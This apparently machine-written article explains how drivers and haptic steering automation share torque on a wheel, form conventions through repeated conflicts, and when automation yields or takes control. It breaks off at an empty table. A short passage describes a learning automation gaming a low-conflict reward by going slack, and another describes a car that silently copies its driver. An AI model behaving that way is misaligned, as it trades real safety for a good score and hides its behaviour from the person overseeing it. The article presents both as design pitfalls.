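# Conventions between a driver and adaptive steering automation: how they form and how automation can adjust to a changing driver

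## How a driver and an automation steer together, and how they come into conflict

Steering automation turns a car's steering wheel with a motor, using cameras and other sensors to work out where the car should go. Most systems on sale are what the engineering body SAE International calls Level 2, where the automation handles steering and speed while the driver watches the road and has to step in when something goes wrong. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* that the driver also remains legally responsible.

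A driver and an automation that steer a car together will sometimes disagree. For example, the driver may want to pass a stalled van on the right while the automation has planned a path on the left. If they have this disagreement many times, they may settle into a regular way of resolving it, which researchers call a convention. How much they have to resolve depends on how they share control of the steering.

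### Taking turns and steering together

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished traded control, in which human and machine do the same task at different times, from shared control, in which they do it at the same time. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, count commercial autopilots as traded control because the driver hands over the steering, supervises, and takes it back when needed. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, swap the two definitions in their introduction.

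Traded control is weakest at the handover. *Towards Explainable Robots* (Izadi, 2022), a dissertation on shared steering, lists the known problems: a full transfer of control takes time, drivers misjudge who is in charge, and a driver who has been disengaged may not know what is on the road ahead.

Haptic shared control ("haptic" means relating to touch and force) aims to avoid the handover. Driver and automation both apply torque, or turning force, to the same steering wheel, and each senses the other's torque. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) adds the condition that the steering wheel's position must remain the direct input to the car. This condition distinguishes haptic shared control from input mixing, in which a computer blends two steering commands, giving the automation a share λ and the driver the remaining 1 − λ. Input mixing can therefore point the front wheels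 in a different direction from the one the driver is steering in, which haptic shared control does not allow.

Abbink and colleagues wanted the driver to always stay in control, to feel continuously what the automation is doing and what its limits are, and to get better performance or less work. They thought forces on the wheel could achieve this. The driver and automation are often compared to a rider and horse, who sense each other through the reins. The rider can tighten the reins for more direct control or loosen them to leave more to the horse.

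Early tests of shared steering had good results. In *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie had eleven people follow a winding road in a simulator while the automation gently pulled the wheel towards the centreline. This improved path following by at least 30%. In a second experiment, the screen stayed blank except for one-second glimpses that drivers requested with a key, and the automation's help reduced this demand for vision by 29%.

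Those comparisons are with unaided driving, but *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compares haptic shared control with traded control. Each run of its simulated track had ten obstacles, two hidden from the driver and another two hidden from the automation, so each partner had to compensate for what the other could not detect. The eleven drivers hit 1.8% of the obstacles under haptic shared control, 3% when they switched the automation on and off with a button, and 6.7% when the automation took over the wheel whenever it predicted a collision. The overall difference between the schemes was not statistically significant. There was a clear difference only for obstacles hidden from the driver, where the collision rate was 28.8% under automatic takeover and 4.5% under haptic shared control.

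In the same experiment, neither the humans nor the automation hit any obstacle they could detect when driving alone, but as pairs they hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both could detect. Only one of those nine collisions happened under haptic shared control, so that method can hardly be blamed for most of them. Still, two competent agents steering together can evidently have a crash that neither would have had alone.

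George and colleagues more recently compared haptic shared control with traded control in 24 drivers, using a situation in which the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist. Drivers reacted faster under shared control, and their peak torque was lower. The average conflict between the driver's and the automation's torque did not differ detectably between the two modes. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal to detect the driver's response in each mode. They also kept both modes deliberately simple.

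### Intent above, impedance below

To say what happens in a disagreement, engineers need a model of each agent. Izadi gives driver and automation the same two-level structure.

The upper level produces an intent, the steering angle the agent is trying to reach. The driver forms this intent by seeing the road and deciding what to do, while path-planning software computes it for the automation.

The lower level turns the intent into torque. The torque depends on the agent's impedance, which is the stiffness and damping with which the agent holds the wheel to its intent. Stiffness acts like a spring, so the agent pulls harder the further the wheel is from the intended angle, and a stiffer agent pulls harder for the same error. Damping resists differences in speed between the wheel and the intended angle, so it matters only while at least one of them is moving.

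Drivers change their impedance all the time, mostly without thinking about it. Their arms stiffen when they grip harder, put a second hand on the wheel, or tense opposing arm muscles, and soften when they relax. A pair of numbers in the motor controller sets the automation's impedance. Izadi keeps these numbers low enough that a driver can push the wheel away from where the motor is holding it.

The driver, the motor and the road all apply torque to the steering column, the road through the steering linkage. A sensor in the column measures how far the column twists between the driver's end and the motor's end. This reading, called the differential torque, serves as a sign that the driver and the automation are working against each other.

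In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a system for teaching advanced driving skills, the sum of human and automation torque also sets the steering command. At the highest assistance level, however, the motor adds a further torque meant to cancel whatever the driver applies. If the cancellation were perfect, the driver could not turn the wheel at all, whereas a determined driver can still turn a stiff wheel a little.

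### What the wheel does when the two disagree

Izadi's equations describe a moving wheel, but the simplest case already shows the problem. Suppose the wheel has come to rest, so that damping and inertia drop out. Ignore the road torque, let the motor turn one-to-one with the column, and treat the torque sensor as rigid. (In the simulations it is hundreds of times stiffer than the driver's arm.) Write θ for the wheel angle, θH and θA for the intents of the human and the automation, and kH and kA for their stiffnesses. The two torques must then cancel:

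kH·(θH − θ) + kA·(θA − θ) = 0

Solving for the wheel angle gives

θ = (kH·θH + kA·θA) / (kH + kA)

The wheel settles at an average of the driver's and the automation's intents, weighted by stiffness. This looks like the blending formula of input mixing, with the automation's share λ equal to kA/(kH + kA). Unlike in input mixing, where a designer fixes the share, the driver can change it during a manoeuvre by tightening their grip.

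The differential torque at rest follows from the same balance. It equals kH·kA/(kH + kA), multiplied by the gap between the two intents.

Suppose a driver steers toward +10° to pass an obstacle on the right, while the automation steers toward −10° to pass it on the left. The torques below assume that the driver's arm stiffness is 3 newton-metres (Nm) per radian, the higher of the two values simulated in *Learning and Leveraging Conventions in the Design of Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2023).

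| Automation's stiffness | Wheel angle | Differential torque |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the driver's | about +8.2° | about 0.10 Nm |
| Equal to the driver's | 0° | about 0.52 Nm |
| Ten times the driver's | about −8.2° | about 0.95 Nm |

When the driver and the automation are equally stiff, their two plans average out and the car goes straight into the obstacle, though either plan alone would have avoided it. Izadi and Ghasemi also find a collision at equal impedance when they simulate a whole vehicle at 20 metres per second. With a soft automation, the vehicle stays close to the driver's path, and with a stiff one it stays close to the automation's. The "driver" in these runs was a second controller, so they confirm the mechanics but don't show what a person would do on feeling the wheel resist.

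Differential torque measures how hard the driver and the automation are pulling against each other, not how much danger they are in, so using it as an alarm calls for caution. In the last column of the table, the crash occurs at the middle reading, and the highest reading comes from a car that clears the obstacle on the side the driver did not want.

On a real road the tyres also exert a torque that pulls the steering wheel back towards centre. If that torque grows in proportion to the steering angle, as it did in Griffiths and Gillespie's simulator, it adds a third stiffness to the denominator. All the angles get smaller but keep their signs, so even the agent that prevails steers less sharply than it intended.

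### The kinds of conflict

Opposite intents are the most dramatic of several kinds of conflict. *Negotiating the Steering Control Authority within Haptic Shared Control Framework* (2020), a conference paper that contributed to Izadi's dissertation, sorted conflicts into four types. The dissertation lists opposite intents and several others, and the static balance shows what happens in each.

The driver and the automation have **opposite intents** when they choose different sides of an obstacle, or when the driver wants to change lanes and the automation is built to stay in the current one. Compromise is dangerous in these cases because the middle course may be one that neither would have taken.

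**One agent misses the obstacle.** An automation that has not detected an obstacle keeps holding the wheel straight. If the driver's target is +10°, the automation's is 0° and the two are equally stiff, the wheel settles at +5°, half of what the driver judged necessary. Griffiths and Gillespie deliberately created this conflict in their experiment by giving the automation information about the road but not the obstacles on it. They kept its spring light, at 1.2 Nm per radian, and capped its torque at 0.82 Nm, well below what a person can overcome. Even so, according to Abbink and colleagues, the drivers worked harder and hit more obstacles with the assistance than without it.

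**Too much or too little steering.** The driver and the automation agree on which side to pass the obstacle but judge its size or position differently. If one intends to turn the wheel to +10° and the other to +6°, and both are equally stiff, the wheel settles at +8°. Whether this mildest kind of conflict matters depends on how much room there is. The car will hit the obstacle if clearing it takes at least +10°.

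A driver and an automation can conflict through bad timing, when both choose the same manoeuvre but one starts it earlier. Until the other starts, the effect is the same as if it had not detected the obstacle. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator, obstacles came into view about four seconds ahead of the car, so a one-second delay used up about a quarter of the available time.

Izadi also counts disturbances from the road, which neither agent intended and either may mistake for the other's doing.

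Conflict is a problem even when it doesn't cause a crash. Some of the drivers in Abbink and colleagues' studies complained of fighting the system. In George and colleagues' experiment, the more the two torques opposed each other, the less the drivers felt that the vehicle understood their intentions. During a conflict, the automation can hold the wheel less stiffly or more stiffly, or change its own intent. To choose well among these responses, it needs some model of each agent's intent.

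### Costs, rewards and equilibria

Engineers usually express an agent's goals as a cost function, a formula that gives every possible action a number, with lower numbers for better actions. The automation in Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, for example, scored steering plans for the next six seconds by adding two penalties, one for turning the wheel quickly (with a weight of 0.05) and one for straying from the centreline (with a weight of 10). It searched for the plan with the lowest total that avoided every detected obstacle, and repeated the search with new measurements as the car moved.

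Izadi and Ghasemi describe the driver in the same way. Their formula penalises distance from a path on the right of the obstacle, distance from a path on the left, and steering effort. Each of these is multiplied by a preference weight, so a driver who likes to pass on the right has a large weight on the right-hand path. The formula is useful if it predicts what drivers do, whether or not they do this arithmetic in their heads.

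Searching for the lowest cost requires a model that predicts where each plan would lead. Reinforcement learning instead finds good behaviour by trial and error. A program observes the situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Learning from scratch can take hundreds or thousands of trials, more than a driver will sit through, so much of the training has to happen in simulation. The program also learns exactly the behaviour that earns reward. If it is rewarded only for low differential torque, an automation that can change its own stiffness will do best by keeping that stiffness as low as possible, even when the driver has not seen an obstacle.

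With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither agent can do better by changing its own action alone. (Izadi and Ghasemi's printed conditions have each agent maximising its cost, which must be a slip, since both are trying to keep it low.) An equilibrium can be a poor outcome. If each agent cares mainly about its own path, both may keep pulling in opposite directions, because an agent that eased off alone would let the car move further from where it wants the car to be.

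There can also be more than one equilibrium. Suppose the driver and the automation each choose to go left or right. If they choose different sides, the car crashes, at a cost of 10 to each. If both go right, the cost is 0 to the driver and 1 to the automation. If both go left, the cost is 1 to the driver and 0 to the automation. Going right together is an equilibrium because either one would raise its own cost to 10 by switching alone. Going left together is an equilibrium for the same reason. The crash is not an equilibrium, but the costs don't determine which side the pair will take.

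## What a convention is and how repeated interaction produces one

Because the costs don't determine which side to choose, something else has to lead the driver and the automation to the same one. One side may stand out, or the driver may give an instruction. Otherwise the pair can rely only on its past encounters. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on problems like this, in which people benefit from coordinating and can do so in more than one way.

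### Lewis's definition

For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is a standard example. Driving on the left would work just as well, but nobody has a reason to switch while everyone else keeps right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists five conditions that Lewis placed on such a regularity. The table applies them to a driver and steering automation that always pass obstacles on the right. As in the left/right game, each agent receives a penalty of 10 for a crash, and whichever agent gives up its preferred side receives a penalty of 1.

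| Lewis's condition | A pair that passes on the right |
|---|---|
| Everyone follows the regularity | Both steer right at every obstacle |
| Everyone expects the others to follow it | The driver expects the automation to go right, and the automation predicts that the driver will |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes | Both do far better by matching than by crashing |
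| Everyone wants all to follow it, provided nearly all do | When one goes right, both do better if the other does too |
| There is an alternative that everyone would want to follow on the same terms | When one goes left, both do better if the other does too |

Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

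The pair in the table fits the third condition only loosely, since each agent prefers a different side. Game theorists call this an impure coordination problem. A convention is still possible as long as the agents care much less about which side they choose than about whether their choices match.

Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor have argued that a solution can also be more or less arbitrary. In right-hand traffic, a van stalled at the kerb leaves more room on its left, so most pairs would pass it on the left whatever their history. A van stalled in the middle of a wide one-way street leaves about equal room on both sides, so the choice of side depends more on convention.

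Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, start from Lewis's arbitrary solution and emphasise where it comes from. Partners who interact repeatedly build up shared knowledge of their history, which Shih and colleagues call a convention. They use it to explain why teammates work together better than strangers and why friends develop slang that outsiders can't follow.

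Together, the two accounts give a definition that suits steering, in which a convention is one of several workable solutions to a recurring coordination problem, the one a particular pair has settled on through repeated interaction. Lewis was describing whole populations, but a driver and an automation may have a convention that holds only in one car. Izadi and Ghasemi add that conventions can change over time, and they use the preference weights in each agent's cost function as a proxy for them.

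### Rules, habits and settings

Some matched behaviour comes from the task itself. Avoiding the van is always a task rule, and if a concrete barrier closes the left side of the road, passing on the right becomes one too, because every competent pair has to do it. A designer can check for a task rule by imagining a different driver, who would still have to avoid the van but may choose a side differently.

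A driver's habit doesn't depend on the automation. For example, someone may pass on the right in every car, including cars with no steering automation. This habit can become part of a convention if the automation learns to predict the right-hand pass and the driver learns to rely on the automation to steer that way too. Each then has a reason to go right because the other is likely to do so.

A preset mode, such as a menu option that makes the automation follow the driver's choice of side, is harder to classify. Under the definition above, the setting is an instruction, because the automation would apply it at the first obstacle, without any shared history, and would do the same for the next driver. A convention might later grow from it. Lewis might accept the resulting behaviour as a convention already, since he allowed one to begin with an explicit agreement.

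In one-sided adaptation, one agent learns to fit the other, whose behavior stays the same. Their steering ends up as well matched as under a convention, so an observer could easily confuse one-sided adaptation with a convention.

### A car that silently copies its driver

An automation might start out planning to pass on the left. It would record which side its driver takes and, after a few weeks, switch to the right without notifying the driver. From then on, the driver and the automation would always choose the same side.

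Lewis would not call this shared steering pattern a convention, because the driver has no expectation about the automation and may not even know that it plans which side to take. The automation does predict the driver, but the information behind the pattern is stored only in the car's memory.

The driver will notice nothing as long as the pattern lasts. But the driver may want to pass on the left because a child is standing on the right. The automation still steers right, and if driver and automation are equally stiff, the wheel stays near the centre. A driver who knew what the car had learned could have gripped the wheel harder from the start. A software update could also erase the record, so that the automation pulls left at the next obstacle and the driver has no idea why the car has got worse.

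Mutual expectation therefore matters to an engineer, but Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, in which each person knows that the others know, and so on without end, does not. Philosophers have also criticized this requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ken Binmore and Richard Moore among the critics. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as in an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only possible one.

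In steering, the most important predictions are the driver's prediction of what the automation will do and the automation's prediction of what the driver will do. It also helps if the automation can estimate what the driver expects from it, because it can then predict when a change of plan will surprise the driver.

### Two agents learning at once

Two agents that start out disagreeing can reach a convention by following a simple learning rule. At each obstacle, each agent picks the side it has seen the other choose more often, and tosses a coin if the counts are equal. Game theorists call this kind of learning fictitious play. The mathematician George Brown introduced it in 1951 as a way to play through a game mentally, but researchers now mostly apply it to real repeated encounters.

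Both agents start with expectations, written as counts. The driver behaves as if the automation had already gone right twice and left once. The automation behaves as if the driver had gone right once and left twice. The table shows one possible run, in which the coin flips at the second encounter send the driver right and the automation left.

| Encounter | Driver's count of the automation's choices | Automation's count of the driver's choices | Driver goes | Automation goes |
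|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 right, 1 left | 1 right, 2 left | right | left |
| 2 | 2 right, 2 left | 2 right, 2 left | right (coin) | left (coin) |
| 3 | 2 right, 3 left | 3 right, 2 left | left | right |
| 4 | 3 right, 3 left | 3 right, 3 left | coin | coin |

At the third encounter, each agent gives way to the other and they swap sides. People do the same in a narrow corridor when both step aside in the same direction. The swap makes the counts equal again, so the agents toss coins at every second encounter until they match.

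Each round of tosses has a one-half chance of producing a match, so a pair needs two rounds on average. The rounds come at encounters 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the first match comes at the fourth encounter on average. After the sixth encounter, one pair in eight has still not matched.

Once the agents match, they stay matched. If both go right at the second encounter, each has a count of 3 right and 2 left, and every further match adds to right's lead. The growing lead makes the convention stable but also makes the automation slow to follow a driver who later changes.

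If the driver ignores the counts and always goes right, the automation fails to match the driver at the first encounter, picks either side with equal probability at the second, and is certain to go right by the third. If the automation always went left instead, a driver who followed the counts would switch to the left just as fast. Two agents that both adjust to each other can therefore take longer to agree than a pair in which only one adjusts.

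The rule above ignores the small difference in cost between the two sides. Agents that minimise their expected cost do much worse with these starting counts. At a tie, going right costs the driver 5 on average and going left costs 5.5, so the driver goes right instead of tossing a coin. The automation's costs are reversed, so it goes left. They then choose different sides at each of the first sixteen encounters, because their weak preferences remove the randomness that would have let them match.

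Fictitious play wrongly assumes that the partner has a fixed strategy, possibly with some randomness in it, when in this game the partner is learning too. An agent that only keeps totals can't notice that the other has been alternating between right and left. More sophisticated learners can detect such patterns. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that the learners they studied almost always end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Their proof requires each learner to start by giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use, and critics see no reason to expect that.

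A signal that both agents can observe lets them coordinate more quickly. Traffic lights work like this, and Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf have proposed that conventions in general are ways of tying actions to shared signals. For example, a driver and an automation might both go to whichever side has more room. If each side has more room half the time, each agent's average loss is 0.5 per encounter. The game also has an equilibrium in which the two randomise independently, but then they crash about half the time and each loses about 5.3 on average.

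Both agents must also treat the same past encounters as similar. After a driver has passed five parked vans on the right, the automation might predict a right-hand pass at every obstacle, only at vans, or only where the right lane is clear. Robert Sugden argues that this is a further coordination problem, which most models of learning assume the players have already solved.

### Separating the task from the partner

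Shih and colleagues wanted an agent to keep what it has learned about a task when its partner changes, and what it has learned about a partner when the task changes. They assume a game in which both players receive the same reward. A table of values, called a Q-function, gives the total reward to expect from each combination of actions in each situation. The partner uses it to value each of its own actions, assuming the learning agent responds as well as possible.

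They then define the partner's convention as a function that takes the situation and this list of values and returns an action. If a barrier closes the left side, one action clearly has the highest value, and nearly every partner will choose it. If both sides are open, the best actions tie, and partners differ in which one they choose. Wherever the list stays the same, the partner should act as before, even if rewards change elsewhere in the task.

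This is narrower than the shared knowledge Shih and colleagues started with. In the formal model, only the partner has a convention, which exists before the first encounter, and the partner doesn't adapt. The learning agent is like the car that silently copies its driver.

Their agent is a neural network in parts. A single **task module** serves all partners. It receives the situation s and produces a probability for each action a, written gᵗ(a|s), along with a set of internal numbers z that describe the situation. Each partner i also has a **partner module**, which receives only z and produces its own probabilities, gᵖᵢ(a|z). The agent multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

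πᵢ(a|s) = gᵗ(a|s) · gᵖᵢ(a|z) / Zᵢ

Here πᵢ is the agent's policy with partner i, and Zᵢ is the rescaling factor. Because the modules' outputs are multiplied, either module can make an action very unlikely. The invented numbers below show this for a van with room on both sides.

| | Right | Left | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task module | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Module for a new driver | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
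| **Choice with the new driver** | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Module after learning that the driver goes right | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Choice with the familiar driver** | 0.88 | 0.11 | under 0.01 |

The agent already avoids hitting the van. Steering to either side is sensible, so it only has to learn which side the new driver prefers.

The product alone does not guarantee such a tidy division. The task module could give every action the same probability and leave each partner module to learn about vans for itself. The agent would perform equally well with its training partners, but would have nothing to reuse with a new one. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

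D(s) = Σₐ | gᵗ(a|s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s) |

The penalty is zero when the task module's probabilities equal the average of the agent's policies across all n training partners. The task module learns the action that every partner calls for or, when partners differ, how often each action has been the right response. During training, the agent plays with each partner in turn and adjusts the network to earn more reward while keeping λ times the average penalty low. In the experiments, λ ranged from 0 to 0.5.

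Shih and colleagues prove that this average is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps all the relevant information about what the next partner will need in that situation. The proof assumes that the agent's best response to each partner action is always a single definite action. The share of partners for whom "right" is the best response is then also the probability that "right" will be the best response to the next partner.

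Without this assumption, very different sets of partners can have the same average. The average is 50:50 if half the partners need the agent to go right and half need it to go left, but also if every partner needs the agent to toss a coin.

The model makes two further assumptions that fit drivers badly. It assumes that new partners come from the same population as the training partners, so a module trained on cautious commuters may lead the automation to predict a delivery driver's behavior wrongly. It also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation does not help predict their choice in another. A driver who passes vans on the right may well pass skips on the right too, but a model that keeps a separate average for each situation cannot use the first choice to predict the second.

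To adapt to a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, starts a fresh partner module and trains both. For a new task, it freezes the partner modules and retrains the task module with some of its old partners. It can then combine the retrained task module with the frozen modules of its other old partners. Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when the agent succeeds with these partners without having practiced the new task with them.

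### Do people carry a convention to a new task?

Reusing a convention in a new task works only if partners keep to it when the task changes. Shih and colleagues tested whether people do this, using 23 pairs who sat in separate rooms and could not communicate. In each round, each partner chose one of four options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. The pair scored a point if both chose the same arm and it was a good one. Afterwards, they saw each other's choice.

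The training task had three situations. Situation A had one good arm. Situations B and C had two each, so the pairs had to settle on one in each of them. After five tries at each situation, the pairs moved on to a test task, where situation C kept the same two good arms but situation B had a different set.

| Situation | Pairs that succeeded on the first try in training | Pairs that succeeded on the first try in the test |
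|---|---|---|
| B (the good arms changed) | 9 of 23 | 11 of 23 |
| C (the good arms stayed the same) | 13 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

Five rounds of practice together hardly helped the pairs coordinate on new options, but they coordinated almost perfectly on familiar ones. By the end of training, 22 pairs had agreed on an arm in situation C, and in 21 of those pairs both partners chose that arm again on the first try of the test.

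However, the experiment does not show whether the pairs had formed conventions or only matching habits, because nobody changed partners. Each player could simply have repeated the arm that had last worked, without thinking about the partner. The arms were also not equally attractive, since 18 of the 22 pairs had settled on the one further to the left. If the experimenters had reshuffled the pairs and everyone had repeated their last choice, about 70% of the new pairs would still have matched. A control group with new partners would have shown how much of the success depended on knowing the partner.

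### How the trained agents did

In computer experiments, Shih and colleagues compared their method with three others. One trained a single network for all partners, and another used separate partner modules but no penalty. The third, First-Order MAML, trains a network to adapt quickly to new data. Shih and colleagues' method generally did best when it included the penalty.

The first task was a larger version of the arm-choosing game, with four situations and eight arms. The partners were programs. The researchers wrote some to pick one good arm and stick to it, while others had learned by playing against copies of themselves, and others imitated the human pairs' choices. With λ at 0.5, the task module's output came close to the true average of the best responses. Even with no penalty, it came closer than the rival methods did, so the split into modules seems to account for part of the accuracy.

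In the block-placing task, two players rebuild a pattern on a two-by-two grid in six total turns. The learning agent moves a red block and can see the pattern. Its partner moves a blue block but can't see the pattern, so the agent has to use its moves to show the partner where the blue block belongs. One scripted partner might place the blue block at the top right whenever the agent opens with red at the top left, while another responds differently to the same opening. The meaning of the opening move is a convention, while the correct placement of the red block is a task rule. The penalty also helped the agent adapt to new partners in this task.

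In both tasks, the agent also coordinated better than the modular alternative when the researchers changed the task but kept the same partners. The researchers had programmed these partners to keep their conventions, so the result shows that the agent can exploit a convention that persists, but it is not evidence that a partner's convention will persist.

The last task was a small version of Hanabi, with one colour and five ranks. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. Shih and colleagues tested this task only with new partners, because they had no straightforward way to change it while keeping the conventions intact.

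No person played live with the trained agents in any of these tests. The actions were also discrete choices, such as which arm to pull, whereas steering is continuous, and the driver and the automation push on each other while both are still deciding.

### What physically coupled people settle on

Experiments on people joined by a simulated spring come closer to a shared steering wheel. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, had 15 pairs move robot handles from the same starting point to the same target. Each player also had to pass through a point that the partner couldn't see. One point was early in the movement and below the straight line to the target, and the other was late and above it. A spring pulled the two hands together, and both players had to keep its force low. The easiest solution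 was for both to take a path through both points.

All 15 pairs developed a stable joint strategy over about 120 movements. When the spring disappeared, both players soon went back to the paths they had taken alone. A habit would probably have lasted longer, so the joint path seems to have depended on the partner. When asked afterwards what their partner had been doing, the players gave no consistent answer. This supports the view that people can coordinate using only accurate predictions of each other, without the common knowledge that Lewis required.

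How the pairs coordinated depended on what they could perceive. Some players only felt the spring's force, some also saw it as an arrow, and some saw the partner's cursor as well. Pairs who saw the cursor learned faster and moved almost in unison. Pairs who only felt the force tended to take turns, each leading towards their own point and then letting the partner pull them towards the other. In the researchers' simulations, players took turns in the same way when each planned as if alone. Two agents that ignore each other can therefore produce an orderly division of roles, so seeing one between a driver and an automation does not prove that they have formed a convention. The differences between the groups are tentative because each condition had only five pairs.

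Those pairs had one clearly easiest solution. In *Computational joint action*, De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024) moved the two points so that visiting them in either order took the same effort. This is a physical version of the left/right game, and it was much harder. Only some of the 18 pairs settled on an order, even after 204 connected movements. In some of the other pairs, the players kept switching between the two orders without matching, like the agents in the counting example. In the rest, one or both players ignored the partner and put up with the extra force.

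Displaying the force as an arrow made no clear difference this time. By the end of training, 7 of 18 players who only felt the force were passing close to their partner's point, compared with 9 of 18 who also saw the arrow. De Vicariis and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player's movements, in which players who took account of their partner gave more weight to the partner's latest actions, while the others held on to their earlier expectations. That would favour automation that gives old encounters less weight over time. But the researchers inferred these traits from the same movements they had used to sort the players, so the traits may describe the difference between the groups without explaining it.

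For a designer, the most important result is that some pairs of people failed to form a convention even after 204 disputed obstacles, more than a driver will face in a week. A convention between a driver and automation may therefore take a very long time to emerge by itself, unless one side of the obstacle is clearly better or one of the agents keeps its behavior fixed.

Pairs can also settle on behaviour that is bad for both. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a movement task. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. Two players pushed handles forward against springs, and the sideways positions of both hands determined how stiff each spring was. One side of the target stood for cooperation and the other for betrayal. Over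 blocks of 40 movements, all eight pairs drifted towards mutual betrayal, which is the Nash equilibrium, so they had to push harder than necessary. Eight other people who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

Mutual betrayal is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because each player would rather the other cooperated and the game has no other equilibrium to choose. The steering equivalent would be a driver and an automation that both pull hard whenever they disagree. Their behavior would look stable and predictable to an observer, so stability alone is poor evidence that a pair has found a good way of working together.

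Some of the opposing force may be useful, though. In *Let the Force Be With Us* (2011), participants controlled a pole by pulling on two cords, either alone with one cord in each hand or in pairs with one cord each. Partners pulled against each other much more than a single participant's two hands did, especially when the task required close coordination. The researchers concluded that pairs probably increase their forces so that each person can feel what the other is doing. If drivers do the same, part of the differential torque on a steering wheel carries information, and automation that yielded at the first sign of opposing torque would be harder for the driver to predict by feel.

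## Choosing whether to yield, gain control or change path

When the automation and the driver are steering towards different paths, the automation can change its impedance (how firmly it holds the wheel) or its intent (the path it is steering towards). It yields to the driver by lowering its impedance and gains control by raising it. In path adaptation, it keeps its impedance the same and moves its intent towards the path the driver wants.

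The table shows each response applied to the earlier example, in which the driver's target is +10° to pass on the right and the automation's target is −10° to pass on the left. The driver and the automation both start with a stiffness of 3 Nm per radian.

| Response | Automation's stiffness | Automation's intent | Wheel angle | Differential torque | What the driver feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
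| None | 3 | −10° | 0° | 0.52 Nm | A steady pull to the left |
| Yielding | 0.3 | −10° | +8.2° | 0.10 Nm | The wheel becomes lighter |
| Gaining control | 30 | −10° | −8.2° | 0.95 Nm | The wheel becomes heavy and turns left |
| Path adaptation | 3 | +10° | +10° | 0 | The pull fades and the motor starts to help |

Yielding and path adaptation both put the car on the side the driver wants, but after the automation yields, the driver steers almost alone. If a rut in the road then applies a torque of 0.3 Nm to the steering column, the wheel turns by 5.2°, compared with 2.9° after path adaptation, when the motor and the driver's arms both resist.

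Path adaptation needs more information, though, because the automation has to work out which path the driver wants and check that it is clear. Izadi and Ghasemi have trained an automation to do this in simulation. An automation can yield without knowing either, and it can do so sooner. It can also combine the two responses by softening at once, planning a path on the driver's side, and then stiffening again. If it stayed stiff while moving its intent to that side, the wheel would reach only +5° by the halfway point, and the car would still be heading roughly for the obstacle.

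### Matching the response to the conflict

The right response depends on whether the driver, the automation or both have detected the obstacle, whether the driver's steering is enough to clear it, and how much time is left.

| Who has detected the obstacle | Driver's steering | With time to spare | With almost no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Enough | Change path to the driver's side | Yield |
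| Both | Too little | Change path to the driver's side and steer further | Gain control, towards the driver's side if it is still reachable |
| Only the driver | Enough or not | Yield, and plan a new path once the sensors find the obstacle | Yield |
| Only the automation | Not enough | Warn the driver and raise impedance gradually | Gain control |

These recommendations follow from the mechanics of the wheel, and experiments have tested only parts of them.

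A driver and the automation may have little time to settle a disagreement about how to avoid an obstacle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets international rules for Level 2 systems. While the car is keeping its lane, it limits the rate at which the automation may change the car's sideways acceleration to 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. At about that limit, a car needs roughly 2.3 seconds to move two metres sideways and straighten up. Drivers in Bhardwaj and colleagues' Michigan simulator saw each obstacle about four seconds ahead, so a swerve that gentle would have left them and the automation less than two seconds to notice and settle a disagreement. A car can swerve harder in an emergency, but then the driver has less chance of understanding what the wheel is doing.

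Yielding fails when the driver has not noticed the obstacle. Suppose the driver is holding the wheel straight and the automation is steering towards −10°. If the automation softens to a tenth of the driver's stiffness, the wheel turns by less than 1° and the car hits the obstacle. If it stiffens to ten times the driver's stiffness, the wheel turns by about 9°.

Gaining control fails in the same way when the automation has missed the obstacle, because it holds the wheel straight while the driver steers towards +10°. If the automation is ten times as stiff as the driver, the wheel turns less than 1°. The driver would have to apply 5.2 Nm of torque to hold the wheel at +10°, more than six times the maximum Griffiths and Gillespie allowed their motor.

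An automation can't detect that it has missed an obstacle, because its sensors show only a driver turning away from a road that looks clear. It can, however, check whether the driver's present course would hit anything it has detected. If not, it should yield, whether the driver is avoiding an undetected obstacle or simply prefers another line. If the course does lead to a collision, there is reason to intervene. The strength of the intervention should depend on how reliable the detection is, because sensors also report obstacles that don't exist.

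### What happened when one partner missed the obstacle

The hidden obstacles in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues produced both kinds of miss. The table gives the number of obstacles hit, including when the driver or the automation drove alone.

| | Both could detect it | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation |
|---|---|---|---|
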